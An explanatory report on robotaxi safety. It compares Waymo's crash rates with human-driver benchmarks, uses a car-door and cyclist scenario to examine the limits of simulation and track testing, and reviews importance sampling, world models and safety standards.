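Waymo's benchmark is nearly five times as high as the IIHS benchmark, even though it includes only crashes with injuries and the IIHS includes all police-reported crashes. The main reason is probably location. The IIHS averaged over whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figures include Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which presumably also have many cyclists.

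Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes. This adjustment matters less, because without it the expected number of cyclist crashes would fall from 65 to 44, and Waymo's nine would still be 80 percent fewer.

At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 14 crashes with cyclists in 271 million miles, and nine is not clearly fewer than 14. Waymo's adjustment for location is more sensible, since a suburban average understates how many cyclists a car meets in a city centre. But the 86 percent figure depends heavily on that adjustment. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so other researchers can test the adjustment.

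The choice of benchmark changes which city shows the larger reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's page gives 90 percent for San Francisco and 71 percent for Phoenix, while the rates in the IIHS study give 76 percent for San Francisco and 81 percent for Phoenix.

Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that this is a legitimate comparison with how people drive, but that beating such a benchmark does not make a robotaxi "safe". A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody has good figures for how far such people drive.

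### Company reports and independent readers

Outside researchers depend on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage. It also argues that companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash they are required to, because breaking the federal rules would be a business risk.

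To make the reports comparable with police records, Teoh and colleagues read the narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent of 736 crashes. Such judgements are subjective, but they can be checked against police involvement, which was recorded in the reports for 68 percent of the crashes the researchers judged reportable and 16 percent of the rest.

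*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the crash narratives from all companies. It compares the mix of crash types instead of crashes per mile, so it needs no mileage data. It also shows how the wording of a narrative can mislead a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model drew that conclusion from the narrative in only 7 of them. Narratives also leave out important facts. When an airbag deployed, at least 18 percent of the narratives did not mention it.

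About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside who could be injured. Jang attributes about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of automated and human-driven cars to these empty cars. They cannot explain the low number of injured cyclists, because cyclists are outside the car.

Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 24, someone hit a stopped or moving Waymo in some other way. The review found only four cases with mixed or unclear responsibility, including the child in Santa Monica and a cyclist in Palo Alto who crossed against a red light and hit a Waymo that had stopped in the crosswalk to yield.

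The review supports Waymo's general claim, although it relies on Waymo's descriptions of what happened. It also found a type of harm that the company's comparison omits. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. It also excludes crashes in which nothing hits the Waymo, because police databases do not count untouched vehicles.

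### How a safer fleet can still fail in one situation

A robotaxi fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still be worse at handling a cyclist who swerves around a car door. Waymo's own totals show that such a failure would barely change the averages.

At the assumed rate, the fleet has met about 27 such cyclists. Suppose it had hit and injured every one of them, in addition to the crashes it actually had.

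| | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's actual total | With 27 more crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 210 |
| Reduction | | 82% | 79% |
| Cyclist injury crashes | 65 | 9 | 36 |
| Reduction | | 86% | 45% |

The car would have failed every single time, yet it would still compare well with human drivers overall, and even in crashes with cyclists.

If the assumed encounter rate is right, the actual count of nine rules out such an extreme failure. Even if all nine cyclists had swerved around a door, the robotaxi would have hit only a third of the 27. But a failure rate of 10 percent would produce about three crashes in 271 million miles, which could easily be among the nine. If attentive human drivers failed in 5 percent of the same encounters, the robotaxi would be twice as dangerous as they are in that situation, even though it would be much safer in general.

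Anyone deciding whether to allow robotaxis in a city should give most weight to the total, because it measures how many people get hurt. An engineer deciding what to fix next needs the failure rate in each situation, and should still address known weaknesses when the total is good.

### Can the data separate out doorings?

The published comparisons put all crashes with cyclists into one group. Teoh and colleagues counted every crash in which a vehicle touched a cyclist as a bicycle crash, whatever led to it. Waymo's table does not subdivide its nine cases.

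An outsider could do part of this work for robotaxis by matching crash report numbers. Waymo publishes the numbers behind its totals, and the five known doorings by its passengers have such numbers. At least four of those cyclists were hurt or sought treatment. If all four are among the nine injury crashes with cyclists in Waymo's totals, passengers' doors account for almost half of those crashes.

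Doorings involving human drivers are harder to count. Waymo notes that police data do not include parked cars among the vehicles in a crash, so many ordinary doorings may be missing from the human benchmark of 65. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure to doorings, because a passenger opens a door once per stop, whether the ride was one mile or ten. A fair comparison would need the number of doorings per drop-off for both robotaxis and human taxi drivers.

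If a cyclist swerved around a stranger's car door, the narrative in the crash report might not mention the door. Waymo could get better data from its own recordings, which its researchers have already searched for open doors. It could count how often a cyclist swerved around an open door near its cars, and how often the Waymo car had to brake hard or came too close. That would replace the assumed 10 million miles with a measured figure. If the measured figure were anywhere near that high, Waymo would still have too few real encounters and would have to create more in simulation or on a test track.

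## Testing rare events in simulation and on the track

If a fleet meets a swerving cyclist only once in 10 million miles, engineers can still simulate thousands of these encounters overnight. They can also make a simulated car door open just as a cyclist reaches it, without hurting anyone. But the results apply to real streets only if the simulated cyclists, doors and sensor readings are realistic and the engineers know how often each version of the situation occurs.

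### A family of door tests

The earlier cyclist-and-door scenario used one set of round figures. A test family replaces each figure with a range. The ranges below are rough guesses for a city street.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Cyclist's distance from the door when it starts to open | 2 to 20 m |
| Angle to which the door opens | 10 to 70 degrees |
| Cyclist's speed | 3 to 9 m/s |
| Space between the cyclist and the parked car | 0.3 to 1.5 m |
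| ADS car's speed | 5 to 13 m/s |
| Gap between the ADS car and the cyclist | 0 to 30 m |
| Gap to the vehicle behind the ADS car | 5 to 50 m |
| Light | Bright sun to weak street lamps |

Ten values for each of the eight parameters give 100 million combinations. If each run covers 10 s of driving, ten thousand computers running in real time could test them all in 28 hours. With four more parameters of ten values each, such as road wetness and door length, they would need 32 years. Testing the original 100 million combinations on a track, at one run every ten minutes, would take 1,900 years.

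Engineers call this problem parameter explosion. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo deals with it in Collision Avoidance Testing, a programme of simulated emergencies that helps the company decide whether to start driverless service in a new area. Waymo divides the possible situations into segments and picks representative cases from each. Testing every possible appearance of other road users could by itself make the programme hundreds or thousands of times larger.

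Many combinations are also uninformative. In the earlier swerve example, the car needed a gap of 6.3 or 9.4 m, depending on its delay. Both versions of the car pass at 25 m and fail at 2 m, so only gaps between 6.3 and 9.4 m distinguish them. Waymo likewise avoids adding many cases that are too easy or impossible for its model of an attentive driver.

But how the car drives before the door opens matters too, as it did in Santa Monica. A test that starts five seconds earlier, with the occupied parked car already in view, also shows whether the ADS slows down or leaves more room.

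### What counts as a pass

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of an automated car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that is correct depends on the danger to everyone else. The paper therefore uses a continuous measure, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimates how often it falls below a safety threshold. If the ADS car is 2 m from the cyclist and closing at 4 m/s, the time to collision is 0.5 s, so the run was nearly a crash even if the car stopped closing in time.

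Waymo sorts its scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the software must cause no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the modelled driver. The modelled driver responds faster in tests with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter where people are most vulnerable.

A weakness can still go unnoticed when results are combined across a group. With about 13,000 scenarios, the average group has 370. If ten involved doors and the software failed all ten, it could offset those failures by beating the model in ten others, so door tests need their own limit.

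The collision count also excludes impacts on the rear of the ADS car and any impact while it is stationary, so it would not include a cyclist hitting a stopped robotaxi's door. That is reasonable for a test of emergency driving, but a good result provides no evidence about exit warnings. Waymo also does not estimate the risk that the ADS car's braking or swerving causes a collision with someone else.

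A fair test includes runs in which no hazard develops, for example because the door opens a crack and closes again. Without such runs, a car could pass the test by driving very slowly on every street. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) recommends these false-positive tests for every type of situation.

### Importance sampling

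Suppose a simulator reproduces ordinary traffic and the car crashes in one run in a million. The estimated crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of runs, and its relative error is about 1/√(number of crashes). A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for this. Let x be the conditions in a run, P(x) their probability on real roads and q(x) their probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. After n runs,

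estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ c(x) × P(x)/q(x)

The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight of the run. If the test produces a crash in one run in ten and all crashes have the same weight, that weight is 0.000001/0.1, or 1 in 100,000. The relative error is then

√((1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × n))

which falls to 10 percent after 900 runs.

This is the ideal case, and real weights vary. Suppose cyclists who fall in front of the car account for a tenth of real crashes, but the engineers concentrated on swerves, so only one run in 100,000 contains such a crash. Each of these crashes has a weight of 0.01. In 99 out of 100 test campaigns of 900 runs, no cyclist falls and the estimate is typically 10 percent too low. In the remaining campaign, a single fall raises the estimate to about 12 times the true rate. The average over many campaigns is correct, but a company may run only one.

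The method is unbiased only if the sampling probability q(x) is greater than zero wherever a crash is possible. If the test never includes a fall, for example, no weight can correct for the omission.

### How a wrong frequency distorts the result

The weights depend on P(x), which engineers have to estimate from real traffic. In this invented example, the simulation accurately models how the ADS car responds but not where cyclists ride.

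| Cyclist's position | Collisions per opening door | Share of cyclists in the simulation | Share on the real street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach of the door | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Further out | 0.1% | 90% | 70% |

The simulation gives a collision rate of 0.6 percent, while the true rate is 1.6 percent. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The prediction will also be wrong if the engineers misjudge how often doors open. If doors open in front of cyclists ten times as often as they assumed, the car will hit ten times as many cyclists as they predicted.

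*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes the same problem at a roundabout. If the simulated distances between circulating and entering vehicles do not match real ones, the simulation can underestimate the crash rate.

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) note in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that the available data often contain only typical behaviour. They estimate the probability of rare events with a model of how imperfectly rational people behave in traffic. This can fill gaps in the data, but the result depends on the model's assumptions.

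### Simulated traffic that learns to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to longer stretches of driving. This is difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every time step. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a total weight of almost 14,000, so the estimate can become very unstable.

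The researchers kept most of the simulated traffic close to recorded human driving. At selected moments, a neural network could make one nearby vehicle do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the automated car. The weights therefore differed from 1 only at those moments.

The network learned by trial and error, which works poorly when hardly any moment of driving is dangerous. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together. In a separate experiment, where the goal was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. A network trained this way learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

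| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

The goal in each case was to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent. On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary runs, but once in 310 runs in the more dangerous traffic. If the weights had been equal, about 9,300 runs would have been enough at the paper's confidence level of 90 percent. The method needed ten times as many, probably because the weights varied, but it was still about 2,000 times faster than ordinary simulation.

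Training the network in a different way led to an underestimate of the crash rate. The researchers could detect this by comparing it with results from about 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. A company testing a much rarer event might have no such results.

The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the vehicles around it were simulated. The car's sensors had no physical vehicles to detect, so the track results provide little evidence about perception. The method controlled surrounding vehicles, not cyclists or car doors, so it may save a different amount of testing in the door scenario.

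### The curse of rarity

Two of the researchers later calculated how much harder training becomes as useful examples become rarer. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, define rarity as

r = −log₁₀(share of safety-critical examples)

Under the paper's assumptions, including ordinary examples makes the variance of the training signal at least 10^r times as large as using only safety-critical ones. If one example in a million is safety-critical, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large. The problem also grows as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from.

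Liu and Feng suggest making better use of rare-event data, building models that generalise and reason better, and reducing how often dangerous situations occur. Slowing down beside an occupied parked car is an example of the last approach.

### Waymo's 13,000 scenarios

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists. Its engineers started from the scenarios for suburban Chandler, Arizona, and added situations more typical of dense cities, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked truck or a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk. The examples Kusano and colleagues describe do not include an opening car door.

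Most of the scenarios came from recordings on a closed track. Drivers performed each manoeuvre safely with real vehicles, and engineers then changed positions or speeds in the recording to create an emergency. This preserved much of the real sensor noise. For situations that were too dangerous or impractical to record, Waymo simulated the sensor data as well.

To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with a real car and soft dummies. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with the real one or ahead of it. Requiring a simulator to err on the side of too many collisions is sensible. But the collision check compares only totals, so the simulator could miss a collision in one scenario, add a false one in another, and still pass.

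Waymo's software met the criterion in every group. In one group, however, the new version had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the old version. The old version had braked lightly and passed close by, while the new version braked harder and earlier. Waymo accepted the change as more cautious. A test that counts only collisions can therefore favour software that narrowly misses, so a door test should also measure how close the car came to the cyclist and at what speed.

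### Dummies that give no warning

Track tests use real sensors, but the cyclist is usually a dummy. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues tested an automated car with a dummy cyclist at a French proving ground. The car detected the dummy from 100 m away, followed it, waited for oncoming traffic to pass and overtook with 4 m to spare. The dummy rode in a straight line at 15 km/h, so the software had no change of direction to predict. The dummy in Euro NCAP's dooring test also rides in a straight line.

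Prediction helped when another vehicle cut in. In the hardest version of that test, the predictive system detected the lane change after 0.5 s, while a simpler system took 1.2 s. Prediction did not help when a dummy pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car, and the automated car, which had been travelling at 40 km/h, stopped 3 cm short of the dummy.

Repeating identical tests makes comparison easy, but it lets developers tune a car to the test. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues recommend less regular movements, several road users at once, and cyclist dummies that can turn their heads, raise an arm or lean. A test with an opening car door would need some runs with these signs and, to represent cyclists taken by surprise, some without them.

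### Driving worlds generated by AI

World models are a newer kind of simulator in which a neural network generates camera images from earlier images and the car's planned movement. The driving software responds to the new images, and the network generates the next ones. Unlike a recording, the generated scene can change when the car takes a different path.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) presents generated drives of up to 45 s from seven cameras, and Xiaomi uses the model to test its driving software. The door scenario lasts only a few seconds, so length is no longer the main obstacle. Controlling the scene is harder, because the door must reach a chosen angle at a chosen moment and engineers must be able to repeat the run with new software.

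*ZYT-World* (2026) lists editable roads, road users and traffic lights among the requirements for such tests. But *Point as Skeleton* (2026) cautions that some recent world models offer less direct control over individual road users than simulators that update a box for each vehicle. Simulating an opening car door also requires a door angle, which a plain box lacks.

Errors can also build up during simulation. *HelloWorld* (2026) connects its simulator to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 driving model and explains that this is difficult because the driving model makes decisions from generated images, while the simulator builds on images it generated earlier. *HorizonDrive* (2026) reports that roads and vehicles remain stable despite such errors and shows example sequences. These results are encouraging, but they do not establish that the car would crash as often on a real street as in the simulator.

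Generated images can be useful even if they don't provide a crash rate. *M4World* (2026) adapted a model with a few recordings of a truck hauling a tree, then used it to generate training clips. A detector trained on the clips got better at finding this unusual load and performed about as well as before on ordinary objects. Waymo's trouble with a towed tree in Phoenix suggests that such training could be worthwhile.

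Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, write that their world model can directly address rare cases that standard simulators struggle to recreate, including unpredictable pedestrian movements. The model may well generate such movements, but estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often they occur in real traffic. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, lists a 2025 system for generating rare accident scenes, and draws from another project the lesson that visual quality is not the same as success at a task.

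A more serious problem arises if the simulator and the car's predictor were trained on similar recordings. If those recordings contain few cyclists swerving around doors, both networks may predict that the cyclist will ride straight on. The simulated cyclist then does what the car predicted, and the car passes the test because both networks made the same mistake.

### Do simulated cyclists and doors resemble real ones?

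No published study appears to compare how real and simulated cyclists react to opening doors. Such a comparison would be fairly easy, at least for swerving and braking. The study of ordinary bicycle rides described earlier found 0.59 door events per trip. Researchers would need about 96 events, or roughly 160 trips, to estimate to within 10 percentage points the share of cyclists who swerve. They could then compare the cyclists' reaction times, braking and sideways movement with those of simulated cyclists.

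Falls are harder to study this way, because every cyclist in those recordings avoided a collision. Reconstructions of real crashes could provide some figures, such as how far a rider slides. A bicycle simulator could safely measure riders' reaction times, though people may react differently when they know they cannot get hurt.

The worst shortcut in simulating the sensors is to give the planner the door's exact position as soon as it moves. If a real car needs 0.5 s to detect the door, the simulated car gets an extra 3.1 m to react at the closing speed in the earlier scenario. A simulator that includes perception can also make the door too easy to detect. If it treats the door's window as solid, the simulated door may reflect about twice as many lidar pulses as a real one.

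Engineers could check the simulation by opening a real car door to known angles at several distances on a track and comparing the recordings with simulated ones. The useful measure is how soon the software detects the door in each, because a simulated door can look realistic and still be too easy to detect.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarises the standard's scope as performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. An ADS that works as designed but predicts that a cyclist will ride through an open door falls within that scope.

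The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cyclist passes an empty parked car | A door opens near a cyclist, and tests show that the ADS responds too late |
| **Unknown** | A new situation that the ADS happens to handle | A new situation that the ADS handles badly |

Developers have to reduce the risk from known unsafe scenarios, for example by changing the software or restricting where the car drives. They also have to search for unknown ones until they can justify the remaining risk. The standard does not set a single required number of tests or miles for every car.

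UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument that connects safety claims to evidence. A company might claim that its car avoids swerving cyclists as reliably as an attentive driver, and support this with 10,000 simulated runs. An assessor could still reject the argument if the company had no evidence that its simulated cyclists were realistic.

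Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues describe a UN approach that combines audits, simulation, track tests and a drive in real traffic. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) names UN Regulation 157 as an example of scenario-based evaluation, but that regulation covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so the door scenario falls outside it. UNECE's members have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which includes a safety case and monitoring after the cars enter service.

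The United States relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that federal vehicle standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems and that states control testing and deployment. It also warns that periodic certification cannot keep up with software updates that change how a car behaves.

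### Situations that nobody put in the catalogue

A catalogue of scenarios contains only what somebody thought of or recorded. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on test drives in which a human had taken over. Of these, 106 (25 percent) involved situations missing from its catalogue. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way.

Waymo added the missing situations and says that its catalogue converges on a representative set. A single review cannot establish convergence, but the claim would be much stronger if, for example, 12 percent and then 5 percent were missing in later reviews.

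Engineers can use structured hazard analysis to find some situations before anyone encounters them. In one method, STPA, they examine each action a system can take and work out when it would be dangerous. Waymo used STPA to plan safe recordings on its test track, but engineers could also apply it to overtaking. They might conclude that it is dangerous to pass a cyclist closely when she may have to move left. That conclusion covers a pothole, a dog or a parked car pulling out as well as an opening door, so they don't have to list every cause. They still have to recognise that cyclists may move suddenly.

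Monitoring cars in service can reveal what the analysis missed and correct the frequencies used in the tests. Suppose engineers assumed one swerve around a door every 10 million miles. They would expect three in 30 million miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in about nine weeks. If the recordings contain 30, the engineers can put the higher frequency into the importance sampling formula and recalculate the weights without repeating any runs. They need new runs only for situations the original tests left out.
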